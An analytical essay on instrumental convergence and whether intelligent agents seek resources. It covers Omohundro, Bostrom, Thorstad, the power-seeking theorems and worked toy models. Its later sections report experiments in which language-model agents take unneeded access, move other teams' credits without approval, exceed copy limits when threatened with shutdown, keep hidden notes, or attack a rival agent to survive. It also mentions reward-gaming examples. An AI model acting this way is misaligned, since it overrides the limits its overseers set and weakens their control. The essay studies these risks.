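Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that the robot has a reason to get computers, which it needs to run its search, and money, which it could use to buy chess books and hire tutors. Since nothing in its goal counts against theft, it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better, you should try to get more resources.

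The robot also has a reason to use its resources more efficiently. An improvement uses resources once and then saves them for as long as the robot runs. If rewriting the search program takes 100 hours of computing and saves one hour a day, the robot recovers those hours in 100 days and saves computing time after that. The robot should also put its resources where they add the most wins. If an extra hour spent on openings adds more wins than an extra hour spent on endgames, it should shift hours to openings until an extra hour on either adds the same number. The reasons to acquire resources and to use them efficiently both follow from the premise that resources can produce wins.

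Omohundro's argument assumes little about intelligence. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) describes an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. This is close to a goal-achievement definition, and resources play no part in it. His later work describes intelligent systems as working with limited resources and uses that limit to explain why their designs differ so much.

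### The best design for each amount of computation

A fully rational agent would compare every course of action, taking into account everything that might happen. Self-Aware Systems' *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a set of Omohundro's slides, estimates that this takes on the order of N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ steps, where N is the number of moments at which the agent acts, S the number of possible sensations and A the number of possible actions. If all three are ten, that is 10²¹ steps, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need more than 30,000 years to complete them.

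Omohundro imagines a perfectly rational designer choosing the best system that fits within given limits on time and memory. This is close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. With almost no computation, the best system may repeat one action forever, which works well in a corridor where the reward is always at the left end. With a little more, it can have a fixed response to each sensation. As resources increase further, the best system gains the ability to learn from experience, then to remember particular episodes, to plan, to reason about its own reasoning, and eventually to redesign itself.

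Whether a system can plan to acquire resources therefore depends partly on how many it already has. A system that always moves left can't form a plan to buy processors, even if no better system would fit on its machine. It might still gather resources, because whatever designed it can build in that behaviour. Omohundro includes bacteria among the systems with drives, and bacteria evolved by natural selection to get food without working out why it is useful.

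### Bostrom's formulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he holds that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His list consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. By better technology he means more efficient ways of turning given inputs into valued outputs, so he too lists efficiency alongside acquiring resources.

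Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people with very different goals because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one. An agent might likewise seek resources only because it sees that they would help.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would serve its goals, so the instrumental convergence thesis should predict its behaviour better. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence in this sense could go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island.

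The thesis has several exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and an agent may prefer to think less if thinking uses a lot of resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. Acquiring resources may also not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily reach or use them, or for one that arrives after rivals have taken everything.

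Bostrom expects few of these exceptions to restrain a superintelligence that has no rivals. Once it could build self-copying probes, one successful launch could gradually bring in the resources of many star systems. Even if its goals concerned only its home planet, it could use those resources for defences, or for computers to work out how to run the planet better.

### Thorstad's three claims

Bostrom's sentence moves from a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what the agent will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates these two claims and adds a third, which warnings about catastrophe depend on.

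He uses "Goal Realization" for the claim that certain means would help with many goals. It depends on facts about the world, mainly that most goals take matter, energy or computation to achieve. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares an agent that makes diamonds with one that makes paperclips. The best way to carry energy to the two factories is probably similar, even if the products have nothing in common. Omohundro admits exceptions, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself off. Goal Realization does not depend on how intelligent the agent is, since means such as money would help a foolish person too.

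Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means. It is true only if agents act on their goals, notice that the means would help, and have no stronger reason to hold back. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An intelligent agent is more likely to notice both a useful means and how using it would affect other things the agent values.

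Finally, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of their future. This requires a premise about how agents weigh their goals against human interests. An agent might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might give the harm some weight but value its own goal even more. For example, if a robot counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each chess win as a gain of one, it would disempower humanity to win 10,000 extra games. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

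The word "intelligent" therefore matters most in Goal Pursuit, where it helps explain why an agent would notice that resources are useful. Calling an agent intelligent doesn't imply that it cares too little about people, since Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals. Greater capability would make an agent more likely to succeed in taking control, but Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns only what agents would try to do.

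### Buying computers and becoming more intelligent

Bostrom lists better thinking and more resources separately, but a single action can achieve both. Suppose the chess robot wins 50 of 100 games with one machine. It then buys nine more machines of the same kind, runs its program on all ten, and wins 80 of 100.

Under a goal-achievement definition, the robot has become more intelligent if the new machines count as part of it. By buying them, it acquired resources and improved itself at the same time. If its greater ability then helps it acquire more machines, its intelligence and resources can grow together.

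Under a ratio definition of intelligence that counts wins per machine, buying the machines lowered the robot's score from 50 to 8. The robot still has the same reason to buy them, because its goal is to win games, not to raise this score. So under this definition, we can't simply say that agents will try to become more intelligent.

A robot is bounded-optimal if it has the best program for its machine, and the robot now has a different machine. A program that was ideal for one computer may divide its work badly among ten, so the robot could win more games than before and yet no longer be bounded-optimal. On this definition, acquiring resources gives the robot a new reason to improve itself. Omohundro similarly predicts that systems will redesign themselves to be more rational as their resources grow.

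Chollet's formula has no term for computation, so buying the nine machines doesn't change the robot's measured intelligence unless it lets the robot learn from fewer games. Wang would count the robot as intelligent both before and after the purchase, if it was adaptive to begin with and remains open to problems too hard for ten machines. Whichever definition is used, the robot still buys the nine machines and wins 80 games.

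### Whether efficient systems want less

Someone who defines intelligence as efficiency might conclude that, contrary to the thesis, a more intelligent system should seek fewer resources because it would need fewer for any task.

Whether greater efficiency makes the robot want fewer resources depends on its goal. If it wants exactly 100 wins and each takes an hour of computing, it needs 100 hours, and an algorithm three times as fast would reduce that to about 33. But if it wants as many wins as possible, there is no total to reduce, and each hour now brings three wins instead of one. Giving up the equivalent of two wins for another hour of computing would therefore be worthwhile, though it wasn't before the improvement.

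Even a fixed goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking didn't use up anything it cared about and no other action would serve its goal better.

Some goals do lead a system to seek fewer resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that would limit its own growth because its goal is to use few resources. A wasteful system with that goal would also try to limit itself, but efficiency alone would not give a system this reason to do so.

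Efficiency may even be linked to harmful behaviour. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, argues that harmful systems can use their resources more efficiently than safe ones because no safety limits constrain them, so safe systems would need more resources to keep up. He offers no measurements, but the argument is enough to show that efficiency and good behaviour are different things. His remedy doesn't rely on efficiency. Designers would prove mathematically that early systems run only on specified hardware and use only specified resources.

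A definition of intelligence can influence a system's goals if developers train the system on a score based on that definition. For example, if they reward the robot for its wins minus the cost of its computing, it might develop the goal of using less computing. It might instead learn a slightly different goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, when keys were plentiful, collected the keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, a robot rewarded for low computing costs might learn to keep the recorded costs low, for instance by using unmetered machines.

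### Which systems count as evidence

The definition of intelligence determines which systems the thesis is about. A thermostat can be bounded-optimal, and a ratio definition can give its highest score to a program that uses few resources but solves only one puzzle in twenty. Neither can plan to acquire resources, so a thesis about "intelligent agents" in those senses would have obvious counterexamples. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an enormous lookup table of AIXI's actions would be highly intelligent. It would take resources in environments where doing so leads to reward, even though looking up an entry involves no planning. The thesis is most plausible for systems that are highly capable and can also plan, which is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligent.

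The definition of intelligence also affects whether the behaviour of present systems counts as evidence about the thesis. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, but when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from Stuart Russell, it refused on moral grounds. Thorstad uses this exchange to illustrate that language models understand people well enough not to pursue a carelessly worded goal at any cost.

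The example is some evidence against the idea that an AI must take its instructions literally, but it is weak evidence about how an agent would act, because GPT-4o could only describe what it would do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that language models are not particularly agentic on their own but can be part of larger systems that make plans and carry them out. Testing those systems would give stronger evidence.

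A defender of the thesis could also say that GPT-4o isn't intelligent enough to count as evidence against it, since Bostrom mainly has superintelligence in mind. But then the failures of simple systems shouldn't count as evidence for it either. In one case Thorstad cites, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. He gives such cases little weight because the systems are simple. Both sides should apply the same standard to refusals and failures.

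A ratio definition makes it too easy to dismiss evidence. Suppose a model that succeeds only by using a vast amount of computation tries to acquire more processors. Someone could say that such a wasteful system isn't intelligent, so its behaviour isn't evidence about intelligent agents. That may be a correct use of the word, but the processors' owners would have the same problem whether or not the system counted as intelligent.

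### Whether intelligent agents must maximize a goal

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post from a project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space. With a million times as many processors, AlphaZero would examine more positions, but its search still wouldn't include the electricity bill. This is a good objection to the idea that capability alone makes a system seek resources, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which is assumed to have a goal in the wider world and some understanding of how computers and money could help achieve it.

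Developers have reasons to build systems more like the robot. Tarsney leaves open whether every sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but he expects people to choose to build agents because systems that can carry out complicated plans can replace human labour. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, also expects military and economic pressure to lead designers to build approximately rational systems.

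Omohundro goes further and predicts that powerful systems will come to maximize expected utility. He reasons that inconsistent agents waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays $10 for each move to a city it prefers, after three moves it will be back where it started and $30 poorer. Competitors can profit from such mistakes, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. A system that can rewrite itself would also look for mistakes that nobody has exploited yet.

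Bostrom accepts the convergence thesis but doubts that such arguments give agents a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent and saves itself some thinking. If correcting the loop of cities takes $50 worth of computing and the agent expects to lose only $30 otherwise, it should leave the loop alone. Omohundro allows for this in his talk, where he expects a system to remove its irrationalities only if doing so is "not too expensive in terms of resources". Tarsney assumes in his analysis that agents maximize expected utility, but he calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical that optimization would always produce such agents.

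The thesis can hold for agents that are not perfect maximizers. Omohundro applies it to companies and committees, which often contradict themselves but still try to raise money. To pursue resources, an agent only has to want something that resources would help with, notice this, and act on it.

Maximization also doesn't guarantee that an agent will seek resources. As Tarsney notes, expected-utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, including one that ranks staying small highest. The person who won't rob a bank could be a perfect maximizer who cares a great deal about the law, so that example is about what agents value rather than whether they maximize.

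Maximization matters more to the catastrophic claim. A maximizer with a single open-ended goal can always use more resources, whereas a satisficer might stop after a modest gain. But a satisficer isn't necessarily safe. If a drastic plan is the first one it finds that meets its standard, it has no reason to keep looking for a milder one.

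## When agents with limited computation gain by acquiring resources

Whether an agent gains by acquiring resources depends on how much they would improve its results and what it would take to get them. Several researchers have tried to replace informal arguments about this with proofs. Most of these proofs are about agents that choose perfectly and use no resources to decide, so applying them to real systems takes further steps.

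### Counting the goals that favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked which actions would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. They used optimal policies to represent "highly intelligent agents". This treats intelligence as goal achievement, because an optimal policy is one that collects the most reward, however much computation it took to find.

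The argument works on a very small graph. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads down a corridor to one room, and the right door leads down an equally long corridor to two rooms. The agent can't come back, and it will stay for good in whichever room it enters. If the three rooms give rewards of 10, 5 and 0 per day, there are six ways to assign the rewards to the rooms.

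| Left room | Right room 1 | Right room 2 | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The right door is best in four of the six arrangements. With other numbers, it would still be best in at least as many arrangements as the left door. This is because in any arrangement where the left room is best, swapping its reward with that of right room 1 makes the right door best, and different arrangements stay different after the swap. The general theorem requires only that the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind the other.

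Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to being switched off. Shutdown puts an agent in a single state it cannot leave, while staying on usually lets it reach many others. If the goal is to maximize long-run average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for most reward functions.

They define the power of a position as, roughly, the average reward an agent could get from there across many possible goals. If each room's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, one room has a power of 1/2, a choice of two has 2/3, and a choice of n has n/(n + 1), so each extra room adds less than the one before. The theorems do not subtract anything from the reward for having more options. If each extra room reduced the reward by 0.01, an agent that didn't yet know which rooms it would like should stop at nine, because a tenth would add only about 0.009.

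The theorems also assume that the agent plays optimally in an environment with finitely many states, knows the rules and can see everything relevant. "Most" means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted once, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others. They conjecture that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they prove nothing about resources as such.

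### Decision rules that fall short of the best

Real systems rarely choose optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that the counting argument requires a property they call retargetability, rather than optimal choices.

A decision rule takes some setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. The rule is retargetable from left to right if a single swap turns every setting that sends the agent left into one that sends it right. Then, for any setting, at least as many of its rearrangements send the agent right as left. If n different swaps each do this, and no two of them produce the same setting, at least n times as many rearrangements send the agent right. For example, with one room on the left and 999 on the right, an agent that picks the room with the highest reward would go right in 999 times as many rearrangements.

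A retargetable rule doesn't have to be intelligent. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and selects the smaller set of outcomes only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number changes the choice, so the rule is retargetable even though it doesn't depend on rewards. A rule that always goes left isn't retargetable, because changing its setting doesn't change what it does.

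It also matters whether the settings affect actions or their outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five moves. Suppose every move except "down" leads to death. A learner rewarded only for the moves themselves will choose one of the other four under most settings, and so will usually die. A learner rewarded for where it ends up will usually go down, because surviving lets it reach many more places.

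Some programs aren't capable enough to be retargetable in this way. DQN, a learning program from 2015, can't learn to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards will make it go elsewhere. A program that can explore three more rooms might find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping their rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

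Retargetability depends on which outcomes a program can find and reach, regardless of how much computation it uses. An exhaustive search and an efficient planner that always make the same choices are equally retargetable. Greater efficiency matters only if it lets a program find plans that its machine would otherwise be too slow to find.

### Resources that pay for themselves

An agent can spend processors and fuel, unlike rooms and game screens, which are options. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this spending directly, in a universe made of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent wants the highest total value across the final states of all the regions.

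Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it ties up some resources for a while, uses none of them up, and produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. They prove that if an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

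An agent that cares a little about the region may still take resources from it. If the agent could lose at most 5 points by disturbing a forest, and the wood would let it gain 8 points elsewhere, every optimal plan still includes taking wood. If the wood would let it gain only 3 points, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

In their toy example, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit to get one unit of energy, which ruins the digit permanently, or spend one unit to flip a digit. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. If it cares about the row 0000 but not the row 1011, it burns all four digits of 1011 and uses the energy to turn 0000 into 1111.

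Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to respond to the suggestion that powerful agents would prefer to trade with people. In the model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking the resources. They also argue that an agent would not leave Earth's resources alone just because space contains more energy, since it can take both. It would do so only if getting Earth's resources used up more than they provided.

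Much therefore depends on the disadvantages of acquiring resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that if an agent gains new options, keeps all its old ones and suffers no other disadvantage, the best result it can achieve cannot get worse, because it can ignore the new options. But in practice, acquiring resources can take time, change the environment or provoke resistance, and any of these can make the agent worse off.

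Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent in their model is more or less omniscient, and that the model may have little bearing on what limited programs would find. They add that limited agents might have extra reasons to acquire resources such as computing power. Only an agent with limited computation can improve its thinking by buying computers. AIXI, for example, would have no use for another processor, because it already considers every possible future before it acts.

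### How the best amount depends on efficiency

An invented example shows how efficiency affects the amount of computing an agent should buy. Suppose an agent with r units of computing reaches its goal with probability

1 − e^(−r/s)

The number s measures how much computing the agent needs, so a smaller s means a more efficient agent. When r equals s, the agent succeeds about 63% of the time. Success is worth 1, and each unit of computing subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff.

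As in the stopping problem, the agent should continue until the gain from another unit, here (1/s) × e^(−r/s), falls to its cost. For any s below 100, the best amount is

r = s × ln(1 / (0.01s))

| s | Best number of units | Chance of success | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 90% | 0.67 |
| 50 | 34.7 | 50% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The agent with s = 100 buys nothing, because even its first unit would add no more than it costs. If a better algorithm makes this agent twice as efficient, it should buy about 35 units. With further improvement, the amount peaks at about 37 units, when s is about 37, and then falls, because a very efficient agent is almost certain to succeed after a few units. An agent may therefore want few resources because it is very efficient, or because it is so inefficient that more would hardly help.

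The ordering also depends on how much success is worth. If it is worth 10 instead of 1, the best amounts to acquire become about 7, 46, 150 and 230 units, so the least efficient agent now acquires the most.

When an agent's goal is open-ended, greater efficiency increases what it gains from acquiring resources, as it did for the chess robot whose goal was to win as many games as possible. Suppose r units of resources produce r/s points, with no upper limit, so a lower s means greater efficiency. Each unit then adds 0.02 points if s is 50, 0.1 if s is 10, and 1 if s is 1. If acquiring a unit always takes away 0.01 points, all three agents should acquire as many units as they can. If it instead takes away 0.01 points times the number of units already acquired, they should stop at about 2, 10 and 100 units.

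The agent with s = 1 is the most intelligent under both a ratio definition that compares how much each agent gets from the same amount of computing and a goal-achievement definition that counts purchased computing as part of the agent. It buys much less computing than the agent with s = 10 when the goal can be nearly completed, but ten times as much when the goal is open-ended. Under either definition, we can't use an agent's intelligence to predict how many resources it will seek unless we also know its goal and the price of computing.

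### The cost of finding a plan

So far the example assumes that the agent already knows how to get more computing. A limited agent may have to work that out, which itself uses computation. Suppose that looking for a plan reduces the net value by another 0.2. The agent with s = 50 should not look for one, because the extra computing would bring it a net value of only 0.15 before that reduction. The agent with s = 10 would still gain 0.47 after it.

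If the search has only a one in four chance of finding a plan that works, the agent with s = 10 can expect to gain about 0.17 before subtracting the resources the search uses, so it should not search either. The agent with s = 1 can expect about 0.24, which is barely enough to justify searching. The resources used in planning can thus remove an incentive that would exist under the theorems, and in this case they deter the less efficient agents first.

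Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the stronger claim that some people make, that the difficulty of computation would prevent an AI from ever taking over the world. Planning the best possible supply lines is a computationally hard problem, Turner argues, but nobody would say that this made it impossible for Hitler to conquer North America. People have limited brains, and some have still come close to seizing enormous power.

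Turner is right that an agent needs only a workable plan, not the best one. His comparison doesn't show that every limited agent will find such a plan or that looking for one is worth the effort. But other people's knowledge can greatly reduce the computation that planning takes. An agent trained on much of the internet, for example, doesn't have to discover for itself that companies rent out processors.

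### What the counting arguments leave out

Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues' theorems but denies that they support predictions of catastrophe. He points out that avoiding shutdown is different from trying to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to take control, but the theorems give no reason to think that it would try. Predicting catastrophe still requires the conjecture about accumulating resources, which the theorems do not prove.

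He also questions whether counting states is meaningful. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. In the example with two doors, this is like putting three such rooms behind the left door. If all five rooms have different rewards, the best one is now on the left in three-fifths of the arrangements. By the counting argument, most agents would then choose Dreamland.

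If that prediction is right, designers can easily remove the danger. If it is wrong because an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting rooms are practically the same, the number of rooms was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour. A defender could answer that the outcomes money or energy make possible do differ in ways that matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it relies on knowing something about agents' goals, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

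Thorstad also objects to treating counts of rearranged rewards as probabilities. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing did not assign values to outcomes at random, and neither does the training of an AI system. The objection is strong, but it is less reassuring about systems whose training selects unintended goals, because such goals can be dangerous without being random.

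The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the problem, first in the draft *Instrumental Convergence?* and later in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that rational agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes between preferring to keep options open and maximizing the chance that they stay open. For example, an agent might avoid locking a door behind it without hiring guards to make sure nobody else ever locks it.

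Tarsney quotes another of Gallow's objections, that some definitions of power make the thesis true but uninteresting. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without losing anything, it is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that even simple results can be informative, because an agent that benefits from power may also accept some loss or risk to get it.

Tarsney frames the problem more generally than Turner and colleagues. He considers agents that maximize expected utility and have randomly generated goals, and he counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If it extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

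Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, because the first gives it only an 11% chance of getting that outcome. We can't say which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its choice, without knowing something about its goals.

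Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Agents with many strong rivals are harder to predict, because seeking power is risky for them and may rule out other things they want, such as a quiet life. He also assumes that agents can work out the best strategy without using any computation. For an agent with limited computation, the chance of near-absolute power would have to justify the computation spent on planning as well as the risk.

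### Whether language-model agents take more than they need

Some tests of these ideas measure only what models say they would do. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), for example, uses one model to rate another's written answers from 0 to 1, including answers to a scenario about organising a climate conference. Experiments in which agents can take resources give more direct evidence.

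*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer in a closed test environment. For each task, it compared what the model took with the minimum it needed. Each model attempted a series of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 task attempts. The conditions varied whether the model faced termination for poor results and whether it was told that people would check its work for shortcuts.

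Another model flagged power-seeking in the records of 51 attempts (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them. After correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases looked more like confusion than strategy, because it treated a visible list of future tasks as permission to start them. Acquiring unnecessary resources was rarer, averaging 0.87% before correction.

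When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged it in all 40 runs. The method can therefore detect obvious cases, but this doesn't show that it can detect subtle ones. The human reviewers also checked only a sample of the attempts the judge had passed.

More capable models did not consistently take more unnecessary resources. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, between 75% and 81% depending on the condition, and the judge found that it took unnecessary resources in 0.8% of its attempts. GPT-5 mini completed only 20% to 38% but had the highest rate, 3.7%. That figure is uncertain, since the overall power-seeking rate the judge reported for GPT-5 mini was only 0.8%. Grok 4 Fast never took unnecessary resources, partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

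Power-seeking was more common when models struggled, occurring in 8.7% of attempts that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The pattern remained after Azarm and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks, but within individual models it was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Longer attempts also give a model more opportunities to do something unnecessary.

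The results depend on what each study counts as unnecessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many models choose tools with more access than the task requires, including after a weaker tool fails temporarily. The low rates reported by Azarm and colleagues don't contradict this finding, because they told their judge to ignore unneeded administrator access where using it was standard practice. Taking extra access may have no downside for an agent, so agents are likely to take more than they need.

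*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents take forbidden shortcuts when these are useful. In one task, an agent has to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can reduce the service's size and request more money, or move credits from another team without approval. In another task, the agent can submit a computing job under an account with a larger quota than its own. Other tasks involve resisting shutdown or keeping hidden notes.

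Ten models attempted seven tasks in eight versions, three times each. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. They took the shortcut in about 17% of their attempts, compared with about 2% for the other eight. When the researchers blocked the permitted route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

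This fits the idea that agents take resources when doing so helps with their task. It is weaker evidence for a general drive to accumulate resources, because the agents stood to gain something specific. The overall rate of 5.1% also includes other behaviour, so it does not measure how often agents took money or computing power.

Two experiments from 2025 put agents under greater pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether agents that could copy themselves on a computer cluster would make more copies than their task required. OpenAI's o4-mini was more likely to break resource limits when told that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies.

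*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulated world where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. These percentages match five of six trials and one of six, so the exact rates mean little. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. GPT-4o needed the energy to survive, so the experiment tests how far an agent will go to get a necessary resource rather than whether it takes too much.

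None of these experiments tests whether greater efficiency makes an agent acquire more resources or fewer. Azarm and colleagues, for instance, ran every model at its default level of reasoning. A direct test would make the same agent more efficient, charge it for extra processors, and compare its purchases when it has a goal it can finish with its purchases when the goal is open-ended. In the invented example, halving s from 10 to 5 should reduce the agent's purchases from 23 units to 15 if the goal can be nearly completed, and double them from 10 to 20 if the goal is open-ended and the price climbs.

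The experiments also can't establish which definition of intelligence is better. In the cloud-service task, a goal-achievement definition gives an agent full marks for keeping the service running, even if it took another team's credits. A ratio definition can count those credits as resources used, but it would count the same number of authorised credits the same way.
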